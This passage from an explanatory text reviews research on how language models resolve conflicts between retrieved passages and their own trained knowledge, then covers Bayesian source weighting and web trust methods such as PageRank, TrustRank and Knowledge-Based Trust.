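In the aspirin example, a passage contradicts the model's weights. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, describe a standard classification with two other kinds of conflict. Two passages can contradict each other, as when a search returns both the JAMA article and an old page that recommends the tablets. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists noise, outdated documents and deliberate misinformation as causes. A model's weights can also be inconsistent. For example, it may recommend aspirin when asked how to prevent a heart attack but advise against it when asked about bleeding. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces such inconsistency mainly to contradictory training text and names only two notable earlier studies of it.

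These conflicts often occur together. If two retrieved pages disagree, the model's belief will often match one of them. That belief may also depend on how the user words the question if the training text contained conflicting claims.

### Counting which answer wins

The usual experiment begins by asking the model a question without any documents and recording its answer. The researcher then puts a passage supporting a different answer into the prompt, asks again, and counts which answer wins. If p₁ is the share of questions on which the model keeps its own answer and p₂ the share on which it gives the passage's answer,

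memorization ratio = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂).

The ratio is 0 if the model always follows the passage and 1 if it never does. It leaves out answers that match neither the passage nor the model's own belief, and there can be many of these.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known version of this test in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They trained T5, a Google model, to answer questions from a passage. For questions it had answered correctly, they replaced the answer in the passage with a random name of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. The model still answered Germany when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

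The model that Longpre and colleagues trained on Natural Questions went back to its original answer up to 20% of the time, and the one they trained on questions about news stories did so up to 75% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, reports that the 2021 models ignored the passage about 47% of the time, but this seems to be a misreading. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, reprint the Natural Questions figures, in which 47% is how often the model gave the passage's answer. It kept its original answer 17% of the time, so the memorization ratio was 17/(17 + 47), or 27%. The other 36% of its answers matched neither.

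Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, got a very different result with better passages. They asked a model for an answer and an explanation, changed the answer, and had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the changed answer. One such passage gives Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites the official government website. They kept only questions on which the model repeated its answer when shown its own explanation, so its beliefs were fairly firm. When given two fluent passages that contradicted its belief, ChatGPT still gave the passages' answer about 96% of the time, and GPT-4 about 91%.

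### Why the results differ

Xie and colleagues also tested the same models on passages with swapped names, and the models mostly kept their own answers. This is the best evidence that the passage explains much of the difference. Swapping a name leaves clues to the old answer. In their example, a sentence describes London as the capital of the USA and the site of the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answers Washington, D.C. A passage written from scratch has no such clues and includes arguments for its answer.

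Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 openly available models on statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". Replacing the bare statement with a fluent supporting passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow the claim, by a median of 19 percentage points. But the fluent support may not be the only cause. Adding a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised one small model's rate of following the statement from 29% to 93%. This filler also raised the rate for most models in the same family, but in other families its effect was inconsistent and often lowered the rate.

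The models also differed in training, and a model apparently learns to rely on its passages roughly in proportion to how often they contained the answer during training. Chen and colleagues repeated the name-swapping test with a system that reads up to 100 passages at once, changing the name in all of them. The memorization ratio was 14% for a version trained and tested with one passage, and 3.6% for one trained and tested with 100. They attribute this largely to how often the passages contained the answer during training. A single passage contained it about half the time, so the model often had to answer without it, while a set of 100 contained it 89% of the time.

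Longpre and colleagues' test may also have partly measured recall of answers from the training questions, which is narrower than belief. Their ratio was 27% for questions whose answers had appeared among the training questions, but only 1.5% for the rest. Chen and colleagues concluded that most of what their own system retained came from this late training on questions rather than from pretraining.

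### Following a passage because the task calls for it

Jeripity Venkata tested five fairly recent models on 450 questions about films, books and similar subjects. Each passage was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. In one condition, the model saw only this sentence and the question. In another, the conversation already included the model's own answer, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. Jeripity Venkata also ran a smaller test on 100 of the questions, telling the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

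| Share of answers that followed the false sentence | Sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, popular subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

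Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagreed because they tested three different situations. When a model sees only the passage, the passage's quality matters most. When the model's own answer is also an option, the strength of its belief matters most. When the model has instructions about which source to use, those instructions override both.

When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. With a different instruction, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time instead of 100%. This suggests that a model that repeats a false sentence has often taken the question to be about what the document says, and can still give its original answer if prompted to.

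The other two parts are weaker. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the experiment never varied the passage's quality. Three of the models followed a bare sentence at least 97% of the time, so fluent prose was not necessary to sway them. The second condition both put the model's answer on record and stated that the sources disagreed, and either change could have made the model more cautious. The paper also contains slips, such as the safety discussion giving GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts as 94.6%, which is the rate for obscure facts in the paper's table.

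Question wording can matter as much as explicit instructions. When Fouilhé and colleagues told Qwen3-14B, a Chinese open model, that a country's capital was some other city and then asked for the capital, it almost never gave the right one. When the prompt instead ended with a phrase such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it gave the right one 95% of the time. They used raw text without a chat format, so the exact percentages may not carry over to assistants. Still, depending on the template, the same model can seem to follow only the passage or only its memory.

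### Right passages and wrong ones

A model could score perfectly by always following the passage if every passage were true, or by always ignoring it if every passage were false. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) therefore tested both cases in *ClashEval*. They wrote 1,294 questions from news stories, drug information, Wikipedia and Olympic records, and gave six models either the original page or a copy with the answer changed.

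| | GPT-4o | Claude Opus (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Page right, belief wrong: gives the page's answer | 90.3% | 90.1% |
| Page right, belief wrong: keeps its own answer | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Page wrong, belief right: gives the page's answer | 60.8% | 31.3% |
| Page wrong, belief right: keeps its own answer | 32.7% | 58.5% |

The two models accepted corrections about equally well, but Claude Opus was only about half as likely to accept an error. A model can therefore be more resistant to bad pages without being more resistant to good ones. The older and smaller models in the test were no better than these two at accepting corrections.

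These models date from 2024, and their successors may do better or worse. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, newer models followed the false sentences more often, but each prompt was just a question with one sentence above it, so the result cannot show a trend.

### What makes a passage win

A model is less likely to follow the page when it is more confident in its own answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of that answer. For every ten percentage points of extra confidence, the chance that the model followed the page fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Even at the steepest rate, a model that was certain of its answer would follow the page only 45 points less often than one with no confidence.

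How often a fact appeared in training has a less consistent effect. Once the models Jeripity Venkata tested had given their own answers, they resisted the false sentence better on popular subjects, though only barely in Gemini's case. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of 31 models were, as expected, more resistant on countries that people write about often, but Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, was not. They suggest that a model trained on very large amounts of text may store even rare facts firmly enough that frequency no longer matters.

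Models resist correction more on facts that change over time than on facts that never change. This is a problem because changing facts are the usual reason for retrieval. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports this result from a comparison of static, changing and disputed facts, in which changeability predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry. But facts like a film's director don't change, and the number of edits mostly reflects how active the editors were. Advice on aspirin has changed, so it is closer to the changing facts in Augenstein's test.

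A model is more likely to repeat a plausible error from a passage than an absurd one. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a drug page gives 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the page and 30 mg with it. When the researchers changed the page to 45 mg, the model answered 45, but when they changed it to 300 mg, it went back to 20. *MillStone* (2025) summarises a larger study, ConflictBank, with a similar result, in which errors that fitted what a model had already learned misled it more than blatant ones. This protects users from the most extreme errors, but a dose that is 50% too high is more dangerous than one that any pharmacist would recognise as wrong.

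A longer passage is also more likely to sway a model, at least if it contradicts the model's belief. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one passage supporting its own answer and one opposing it. When both were full passages, ChatGPT chose the opposing answer 57% of the time. When they cut the opposing passage down to the bare answer, the figure fell to 19%. Cutting the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference.

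Most searches return several pages, and what matters then is how many of them agree with the model. Xie and colleagues varied the mix.

| Passages in the prompt | ChatGPT keeps its own answer | GPT-4 keeps its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 against | 4% | 9% |
| 1 for, 2 against | 30% | 50% |
| 1 for, 1 against | 43% | 65% |
| 2 for, 2 against | 63% | 75% |
| 2 for, 1 against | 86% | 91% |

They call this a strong confirmation bias. The rise from 4% to 43% is poor evidence of bias, because even an unbiased model should keep its answer more often when half the evidence supports it. The even splits are better evidence, because an unbiased model would keep its earlier answer half the time and GPT-4 kept it 65% to 75% of the time. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their older system. When they changed the name in a random half of the passages that contained the answer, the system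 still gave the original answer 52% of the time and the new one 25%.

The order of the passages had a large effect on some models. A small Llama 2 model kept its own answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 83% when that passage came last, while GPT-4 hardly changed. Higher-ranked passages can also have more influence. In Chen and colleagues' system, changing the highest-ranked quarter of the passages altered about 30% of the answers, compared with 8% for a random quarter.

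Irrelevant passages can also stop a model from using what it knows. Given one such passage, ChatGPT chose its own earlier answer less than 10% of the time and mostly said it was uncertain. The small Llama 2 model chose an answer suggested by the passage 92% of the time. This is one way a failed search can make w, the accuracy without the source in the prompt, lower than it would be with no search.

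Models may also pick up the names in a passage but miss its meaning. Chen and colleagues changed sentences such as "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" to say "did not win". When they had altered every sentence that mentioned the answer, their system still gave that answer 71% of the time. Fouilhé and colleagues tested models with negated statements, and the larger ones reacted much more than the smallest, so current assistants probably read such sentences better. Missing a negation would be a serious failing with medical advice, which often depends on the word "not".

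All these experiments use artificial conflicts. Augenstein reports that direct contradictions are rare in pages retrieved for real claims, and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject what they read. With real pages, models made less use of long documents and more use of fact-checking articles, probably because these articles address a claim directly and assertively. Models therefore probably fail to follow good pages less often in practice than the laboratory results suggest.

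### What happens inside the network

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and feed-forward modules, which transform the result at each position. An attractive hypothesis is that some heads carry forward the passage's answer, other components supply the answer learned in training, and the stronger signal determines the final answer.

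Fouilhé and colleagues looked for the layer at which one answer becomes more probable than the other. They applied the model's final output step to the numbers that each layer passes to the next, then compared the resulting probabilities of the remembered capital and the false one. In every model family, the two probabilities clearly diverged only in the second half of the layers. This shows where the answer becomes readable with this method, but earlier layers may already have determined it in a form that the method cannot detect.

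Jeripity Venkata describes 2024 work by Jin and colleagues that identified "memory heads", which promote the answer a model remembers, and "context heads", which promote the passage's answer. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, Li, Chen and Tong found in 2025 that a head can switch roles when the conflict between the two answers changes slightly. Weakening a single memory head may therefore not reliably make a model follow passages more closely, and the effects of adjusting several heads do not simply add up.

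The evidence on feed-forward modules is also mixed. Jeripity Venkata cites work that found these modules can overwrite the passage with stored knowledge. But Augenstein's group could remove most of the neurons it examined in such modules without changing the model's predictions much, although many researchers had assumed that most knowledge was stored there. Nobody yet has a reliable way to control how much a model relies on the passage.

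### Beliefs formed without the best sources

Leaving a source out of training can affect the model's belief in two ways. If few other pages cover the subject, the model has a weak belief or none, and will tend to accept whatever page the search returns. If many less reliable pages cover it, the model may have a strong but wrong belief, and may keep it even when the search returns a correct page.

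The measurements support the first part fairly directly. Less confident models follow passages more, and Longpre and colleagues' model almost never kept an answer that was absent from its training questions. *ClashEval* also comes close to testing unfamiliar sources, because its news questions came from Associated Press stories from March 2024, which were probably too recent to be in the models' training data.

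| GPT-4o | News | Drug doses |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in its own answer | 47% | 82% |
| Correct without the page | 9% | 58% |
| Correct with the right page | 97% | 86% |

GPT-4o had weak beliefs about the news and answered very accurately when given the news passages. The difference u − w from the earlier arithmetic was 88 points for news and 29 for drug doses. The news result is good evidence for the replacement claim when a fact is simple and the page is correct. GPT-4o was less accurate with the drug pages, where its beliefs were stronger, though those questions may also have been harder.

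The second part rests more on inference. In *ClashEval*, both models in the table above kept a wrong answer only about 4% of the time when the retrieved page was right. Wrong beliefs are also often weak. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence on 83% of the questions it had originally got wrong, but on only 57% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference. So being wrong doesn't itself make a belief harder to override. A wrong belief should be hard to override only if the training text repeated it often, and most wrong answers in these experiments were probably guesses.

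The old advice on aspirin is the kind of error that training text repeats. It also appears on many pages that a search can return, which may matter more than how strongly the model holds the belief. If the prompt contains the JAMA article and two old pages, it resembles a condition in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, in which GPT-4 saw two passages supporting its own answer and one against it, and kept its answer 91% of the time. The same less reliable sources would then have shaped the model's belief and supplied the passages that confirm it. The experiment used 2023 models and invented passages, but retrieval seems least likely to repair the effect of an opt-out in this situation.

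A rough calculation shows how much a model's own knowledge protects it from a bad page. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a model trained on the good source holds the right belief on 70% of questions, and a model not trained on it does so on 50%. The calculation uses the rates from *ClashEval* and assumes that a model answers correctly when page and belief are both right, and wrongly when both are wrong.

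| Correct answers (beliefs invented, rates from *ClashEval*) | Trained on the source | Not trained on the source |
|---|---|---|
| Right page in the prompt | 97% | 95% |
| Wrong page, GPT-4o's rates | 23% | 16% |
| Wrong page, Claude Opus's rates | 41% | 29% |

With the right page, excluding reliable sources from training lowers the score by two points. The loss is larger with a wrong page, and largest for the model that is better at keeping its correct beliefs, because a model that abandons its knowledge whenever a page disagrees gains little from having it. By this estimate, training on good sources becomes more valuable as models get better at rejecting bad pages. The table assumes that both models hold their correct beliefs equally firmly. If exclusion also weakens the beliefs that remain correct, the gap with a wrong page would be wider.

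No study seems to have measured this whole chain. Such a study would need to give both correct and incorrect passages to two models that differ only in whether they trained on the source.

### Methods that shift the balance

The simplest way to influence which one a model follows is to change the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that a model followed the passage less when told to use reasonable judgement than when told to adhere strictly to the passage, especially when it was confident. Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that instructions work much better for some models than others, since DeepSeek V3 followed the false sentence 71% of the time despite a warning that the document might contain errors.

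A developer can also train a model on passages that conflict with what it believes. Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to the training data and trained the model to give the answer in the passage. The memorization ratio on familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers and from 21.4% to 25.8% on news questions, so the training also improved the model's reading in general. But every altered passage stated something false, and the model learned to repeat it, so this training suits a system that retrieves only from trusted documents much better than one that searches the open web.

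Contrastive decoding changes how the system picks each token and leaves the weights alone. In a common version, the system computes the probability of each possible next token with the passage and without it, and favours tokens that the passage made more likely:

score = (probability with the passage)^(1+α) / (probability without it)^α,

where α sets how strongly to exaggerate the passage's influence. Suppose that without the article the model gives "take" a probability of 0.5 and "avoid" 0.1, and that with the article these become 0.4 and 0.35. "Take" still leads. With α = 1, the scores are 0.4²/0.5 = 0.32 for "take" and 0.35²/0.1 = 1.23 for "avoid", so the system now prefers "avoid" by nearly four to one. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) reports that its version worked well on passages with swapped names. The formula has no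 term for whether the passage is true, so it would exaggerate the supplement seller's influence in the same way.

Wu and colleagues tried generating one answer with the page and one without it, then keeping the answer to which the model gave the higher probability. Raw probabilities are misleading because models are nearly always confident when copying from a page, so the better version ranks each answer's probability against those of other answers produced the same way, with or without the page. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%.

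Whether an assistant should use the method depends on how often the pages it retrieves are right. The 61.5% is the average of GPT-4o's accuracy with right pages (90.3%) and wrong ones (32.7%), so the test weights the two cases equally. Wu and colleagues note that this is more errors than real retrieval would contain. Their method cut the rate at which the model followed wrong pages from about 61% to 21%, but raised the rate at which it kept its own wrong beliefs from about 4% to 17%. If the share of answers that match neither stays the same, the method would start to lower accuracy once more than about three quarters of the conflicting pages were right. The weight a passage should get therefore depends on its source as well as on the model's confidence.

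Another approach is to detect the conflict and withhold a single answer. Chen and colleagues found that their system's confidence hardly changed when its passages disagreed, so they trained a separate program to detect disagreement. After training on conflicts made by swapping names, it scored 98.6% on conflicts of that kind, but only 13.6% on ambiguous questions with two genuine answers and 28.6% on answers that had changed between 2018 and 2021. Training on all three kinds raised the last two scores to 54.5% and 72.6%. A detector trained only on artificial conflicts can therefore miss the kind behind the aspirin problem, where an old page and a new one were each correct when written.

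Augenstein reports a comparison of many such techniques, from prompts to changes inside the network, in which none was clearly best. Larger models made better use of passages on average, but a smaller model could beat them when it used the technique that worked best for it.

### Graders with beliefs of their own

Many evaluations use a language model to grade answers. The grader receives the question, a reference answer and the answer under test, and decides whether the two answers agree. If the reference contradicts the grader's own belief, the grader also faces a knowledge conflict, and it may mark a correct answer wrong or accept a wrong one that matches its belief. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) warn in *Task Matters* that such conflicts can distort evaluations by models.

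This could hide some of the harm done by exclusion. Suppose researchers test whether an assistant has learned the newer advice on aspirin, using a grader trained on the same old pages as the assistant. If the grader follows its own belief over the reference, it will pass some answers that recommend aspirin, and the assistant will look better informed than it is. Nobody appears to have measured how large this error would be for facts from excluded sources.

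A program that grades answers by looking for the reference answer's exact words has no beliefs, but it makes other mistakes. Longpre and colleagues found that this method sometimes rejected correct answers that used another name for the same thing, and Jeripity Venkata's program could miss short surnames because it ignored words of fewer than six letters. Researchers who need an AI grader can test it with deliberately false reference answers. A grader that follows its instructions should mark answers against the false reference, and any failure to do so shows how much its own belief affects the score.

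## How much a source should count, and how web search estimated it

A model that follows 90% of the passages it reads may rely on them too much or too little, depending on how often they are right. Judging this requires a standard for how much a passage should change a belief. Probability theory provides one for questions with two possible answers.

Suppose an assistant's training has left it with a probability of 0.8 that our 67-year-old should take aspirin, and a search then returns a page that advises against it. Let A be the source's reliability, the probability that what it states on this kind of question is true. If the advice against aspirin is right, the source gives that advice with probability A. If the advice is wrong, the source gives it with probability 1 − A. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by it:

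new odds = old odds × A / (1 − A)

Before the search, the odds of the contrary answer ("don't take aspirin") are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

| How often the source is right | Likelihood ratio | New odds of the contrary answer | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A source that contradicts the model's answer should change it only when the source's reliability is higher than the model's confidence. The same sentence should therefore change the answer if it comes from a journal that is right 90% of the time, but not from a site that is right 60% of the time. A model that uses only the wording will get one of these cases wrong, so the system needs an estimate of each source's reliability.

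The rule also requires the model's confidence in its own answer to match how often that answer is right. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o was overconfident about drug doses and got only 58% right without the page. On a question with two possible answers, a model with a 58% chance of being right should defer even to the source that is right 60% of the time.

### When several pages agree

If several sources are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Four independent sources that are each right 60% of the time have a combined ratio of 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, which raises the probability of the contrary answer from 0.20 to 0.56. But if three of them copied the fourth, the copies add no evidence, and the probability should rise only to 0.27, as it would with one source. A system that counted ten copies as independent sources would reach 0.94.

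False stories do spread this way. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues cite a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines.

Agreement between independent sources is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong, because they are less likely to pick the same wrong answer by chance. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gave a source with accuracy A a weight of nA/(1 − A), where n is the number of possible wrong answers, all equally likely. With one wrong answer, this is the likelihood ratio above. Suppose a model gives one drug dose a probability of 0.8 and spreads the rest evenly over ten others. If two independent sources, each right 60% of the time, name the same one of those ten, its probability rises from 0.02 to 0.82. On a yes-or-no question,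 the same two sources would raise the answer the model considered less likely from 0.20 to only 0.36.

The same reasoning helps to detect copying, because shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of it than shared correct answers. Suppose sources are wrong 20% of the time, there are ten possible wrong answers, and a copier takes 80% of its values from another source. Under the paper's formulas, each correct value that two sites share multiplies the odds that one copied the other by only 1.2, while each shared wrong value multiplies them by 40. If there is only one possible wrong answer, a shared wrong value multiplies the odds by only about 4, so copied yes-or-no advice is harder to detect.

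To recognise a shared mistake, however, a program has to know the truth, which is what it is trying to find out. Dong and colleagues therefore have the program alternate between estimating which values are true and estimating which sites copy. In their example, five sites list the employers of five database researchers. The first site is right about all of them, while the fourth and fifth have copied the third with a few changes. A majority vote gets two of the five researchers right. The program gets four right when it discounts copies, and all five when it also gives more weight to sites that have been accurate about the others. It initially gives a probability of 0.87 that the first and second sites are connected, because they agree on three researchers, but this drops to 0.18 once it has classed the shared values as true.

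Copying matters in real data too. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) examined 2011 data from 38 websites with flight information and 55 with stock prices. They found five groups of flight sites that apparently shared data. The two largest groups, nine sites in all, were right only 71% and 53% of the time. Taking the most common value for each item gave the right answer 86.4% of the time. Keeping only one site from each group raised this to 92.7%, which removed nearly half the errors. For stocks, accuracy rose only from 90.8% to 92.3%, partly because the largest group, 11 sites that used the same data supplier, was fairly accurate.

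Pages can also share an error without copying one another. The older pages that recommend aspirin may each have accurately reported what doctors advised at the time. Suppose the JAMA article comes from a source that is right 95% of the time, five old pages come from sources that are right 70% of the time, and the system starts from even odds. If it counts the old pages as independent, their combined ratio is about 69, compared with 19 for the article, so the old advice gets a probability of 0.78. If it treats them as five reports of one outdated guideline, their combined ratio is 2.3, and the new advice gets a probability of 0.89.

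A copy detector would probably not make this correction. Dong and colleagues point out that outdated values are more common than other errors, so two sites that share one are not necessarily connected. Publication dates would be more useful. If the model learned the value from the same old pages, retrieving one of them also adds no new evidence and should not raise the model's confidence.

### PageRank

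Web search engines had to estimate trust long before AI assistants did. Thousands of pages could match a query, and many had been written to attract searchers. In *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine* (1998), Brin and Page presented Google and its method of scoring pages by their links, PageRank. A page scores highly if many pages link to it, or if a few high-scoring pages do. Each page divides its influence equally among the pages it links to. With N pages and a damping factor d, usually 0.85,

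score of a page = (1 − d)/N + d × (sum of score ÷ number of outgoing links, over all pages that link to it)

Brin and Page printed the first term as 1 − d, which makes the scores add up to N instead of 1 but leaves the order of the pages unchanged. They explained the score by imagining a person who clicks on random links but occasionally gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time this person spends on it. With a damping factor of 0.85, the person follows a link 85% of the time and jumps the other 15%.

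Take a web of three sites, in which A and B link to C, and C links to A. No site links to B, so it gets only the fixed part of the score:

B = 0.15/3 = 0.05

A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C

C = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A + B)

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives C = 0.135 + 0.7225 × C, so C is 0.49 and A is 0.46. A has only one incoming link, but it comes from C, which has the highest score and links only to A.

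PageRank measures a kind of popularity, and it assumes that people link to pages they think well of. The calculation doesn't use the pages' content, so C would score 0.49 with the same links whether it was a medical journal or a supplement seller. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) reports that 14 of 15 popular gossip sites were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank.

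Anyone who can create pages can also create links. Suppose B's owner sets up 97 fake sites that link to B, and replaces B's link to C with links back to the fake sites. B's score rises from 0.05 to 0.45, while A and C fall to 0.01 each. On the real web the owner would need far more pages to have such an effect, but people did build networks like this.

*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) measured how well such tricks worked. The researchers used PageRank to rank 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003, then divided the list into 20 groups with equal total scores. The top group contained 86 sites and the second 665. They checked a sample from each group by hand and found that almost 20% of the usable sites in the second group were spam, as were half of those in the ninth and tenth. These percentages are rough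 because the sample had only about 37 usable sites per group, but spammers had clearly reached the top of the ranking.

AI researchers still use PageRank to measure authority. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) labels 10,000 web domains with the PageRank scores that Google's browser toolbar once displayed. It treats authority as a property of the publisher, separate from the content of any one page. That definition is reasonable, but a model that matches these labels has learned which sites are prominent, not necessarily which are accurate.

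### TrustRank

Gyöngyi and colleagues kept the links but changed where the score comes from. PageRank gives every page the same fixed amount, including fake ones. TrustRank gives the fixed amount only to a seed set, a small number of sites that a person has checked:

trust of a site = 0.15 × (its share of the seed set) + 0.85 × (sum of trust ÷ number of outgoing links, over all sites that link to it)

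Trust weakens by 15% with each link away from the seeds. It also splits when a site links to several others, on the theory that people choose a few links more carefully than hundreds. The fake sites in the example get no trust if C is the only seed, because no path of links leads from C to them.

| Scores in the three-site example | A | B | C | 97 fake sites together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank, before the fake sites | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.49 | – |
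| PageRank, with the fake sites | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| TrustRank, with C as the seed | 0.46 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |
| TrustRank, after C also links to B | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

TrustRank's main assumption is that good sites seldom link to bad ones, and the last row shows what happens when it fails. If B's owner persuades C to add a single link, B ends up with more trust than the seed, because B and the fake sites pass the trust among themselves. The effect is this large only because the example is tiny.

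Gyöngyi and colleagues describe two ways spammers get such links. One is to post them on a good site's message board. The other is to build a "honey pot", a set of useful pages, such as copies of software manuals, with hidden links to spam. A supplement seller could build one around an accurate table of drug interactions that hospitals would want to link to.

To choose the seeds, the researchers first looked for sites from which many others could be reached by following links. Many of the top candidates were spam, because spammers had copied an entire web directory with its many links. The researchers then dropped every candidate that no major directory listed, checked 1,250 of the rest by hand, and kept 178, each run by an identifiable organisation such as a university, a government body or a company. Gyöngyi did all the checking, which the researchers acknowledged could have introduced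 bias.

The 178 seeds were enough to leave virtually no spam in the top five groups when the researchers divided the TrustRank list into groups of the same sizes as before. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by seven groups on average, while good sites mostly stayed where they were.

TrustRank was much less useful further down the ranking. Over a third of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so they scored zero unless they were seeds, however good they were. Keeping only the top ten groups would have lost 45% of the good sites, and 86% of the sites kept would have been good, barely more than the 82% in the whole sample. A follow-up paper, *Topical TrustRank*, adds that no single method can detect every kind of search spam.

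"Good" in these tests meant only that a site was not trying to deceive search engines. TrustRank measures how closely links connect a site to sites that a person has vetted. A hospital's site would still count as good if its page on aspirin were out of date.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

Knowledge-Based Trust estimates a source's trustworthiness without using links. Dong and colleagues at Google defined trustworthiness as the probability that a fact the source states is correct. This probability is the A in the likelihood ratio. They used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion facts, each in a form such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA), from over two billion web pages.

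No one could check so many facts by hand, so the method estimates the truth of the facts and the accuracy of the sources together. It starts by assuming that every source is right 80% of the time. It then calculates the probability of each possible answer from the sources that give it, using weights like those in *Integrating Conflicting Data*. Next, it sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the facts it states. It repeats these two steps with the new accuracies until the estimates barely change.

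An invented example shows how this can settle a tie. Sites X and Y give the same answer to one question, and Z gives a different one. On a second question, X and Z disagree and Y gives no answer. Each question has ten possible wrong answers.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy assumed for X | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy assumed for Z | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Probability of X's answer to the second question | 0.45 | 0.67 |
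| Probability of Z's answer to the second question | 0.45 | 0.08 |

The method rejects Z's answer to the second question because other sources outvoted it on the first. It therefore assumes that sources are mostly right and mostly independent, and that a source's accuracy on some facts helps predict its accuracy on others.

The extraction programs also make mistakes, far more than the websites do. In one of the paper's examples, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs of varying quality produce 12 reports of each nationality from these pages, so a simple count gives a tie. The full model therefore also estimates each program's accuracy and the probability that a page really contains the fact. This keeps a program's error from counting against a good page.

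The scores were almost unrelated to PageRank. All 15 gossip sites scored in the bottom half. Dong and colleagues manually checked 100 sites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method found many accurate sites that few people link to.

Most of the other 15 sites failed because their facts were trivial, such as a site about Hindi films that lists each film's language as Hindi. Nobody appears to have gamed the method, but a supplement seller could publish thousands of correct birth dates and earn a high score unrelated to its medical claims. A site could also copy correct facts from elsewhere, and the researchers had no way to detect copying among billions of pages.

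The method also had limited coverage, producing scores for 5.6 million of 26 million websites and only about 6% of pages. On over a billion pages, the programs could extract only one fact per page. The three-part form, like the LMLM fact table, is poorly suited to medical advice. Because the method relies heavily on agreement, the first source to report a change may look wrong until others catch up. A journal that published new advice on aspirin would be marked down while most sources still gave the old advice, unless its record on other facts outweighed this.

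A publisher's refusals affect Knowledge-Based Trust more than the link-based methods, because it can't assess a source whose text its programs aren't allowed to read. Brin and Page noted that a search engine can return a page it has never crawled, because other sites' links describe it. PageRank can also use those links to score the page.

Other ways of combining sources have similar strengths and weaknesses. Li and colleagues tested many of them on the flight and stock data, and on average the methods found the right value for 96% of items. None was consistently best, and methods that weighted sources by inaccurate estimates of their trustworthiness could do worse than a simple vote. In *VERA*, Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues also conclude that no single method suits all online information.

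### Ratings by people

The alternative is to have people judge the sources. Google pays outside raters to assess search results using published guidelines. The raters consider the expertise and trustworthiness behind a page, and apply a higher standard to subjects such as health. Google uses the ratings to help test changes to its ranking system, but they do not directly determine any page's position.

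Expert lists, such as those from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, rate whole sites instead. The ratings measure an outlet's general standards, such as its record of factual reporting. Anyone who uses them to judge an article has to assume that those standards apply to it and that the raters are fair. An outlet can't raise its score by buying links, but it could behave well while the raters are looking. A rating can also be out of date by the time someone uses it.

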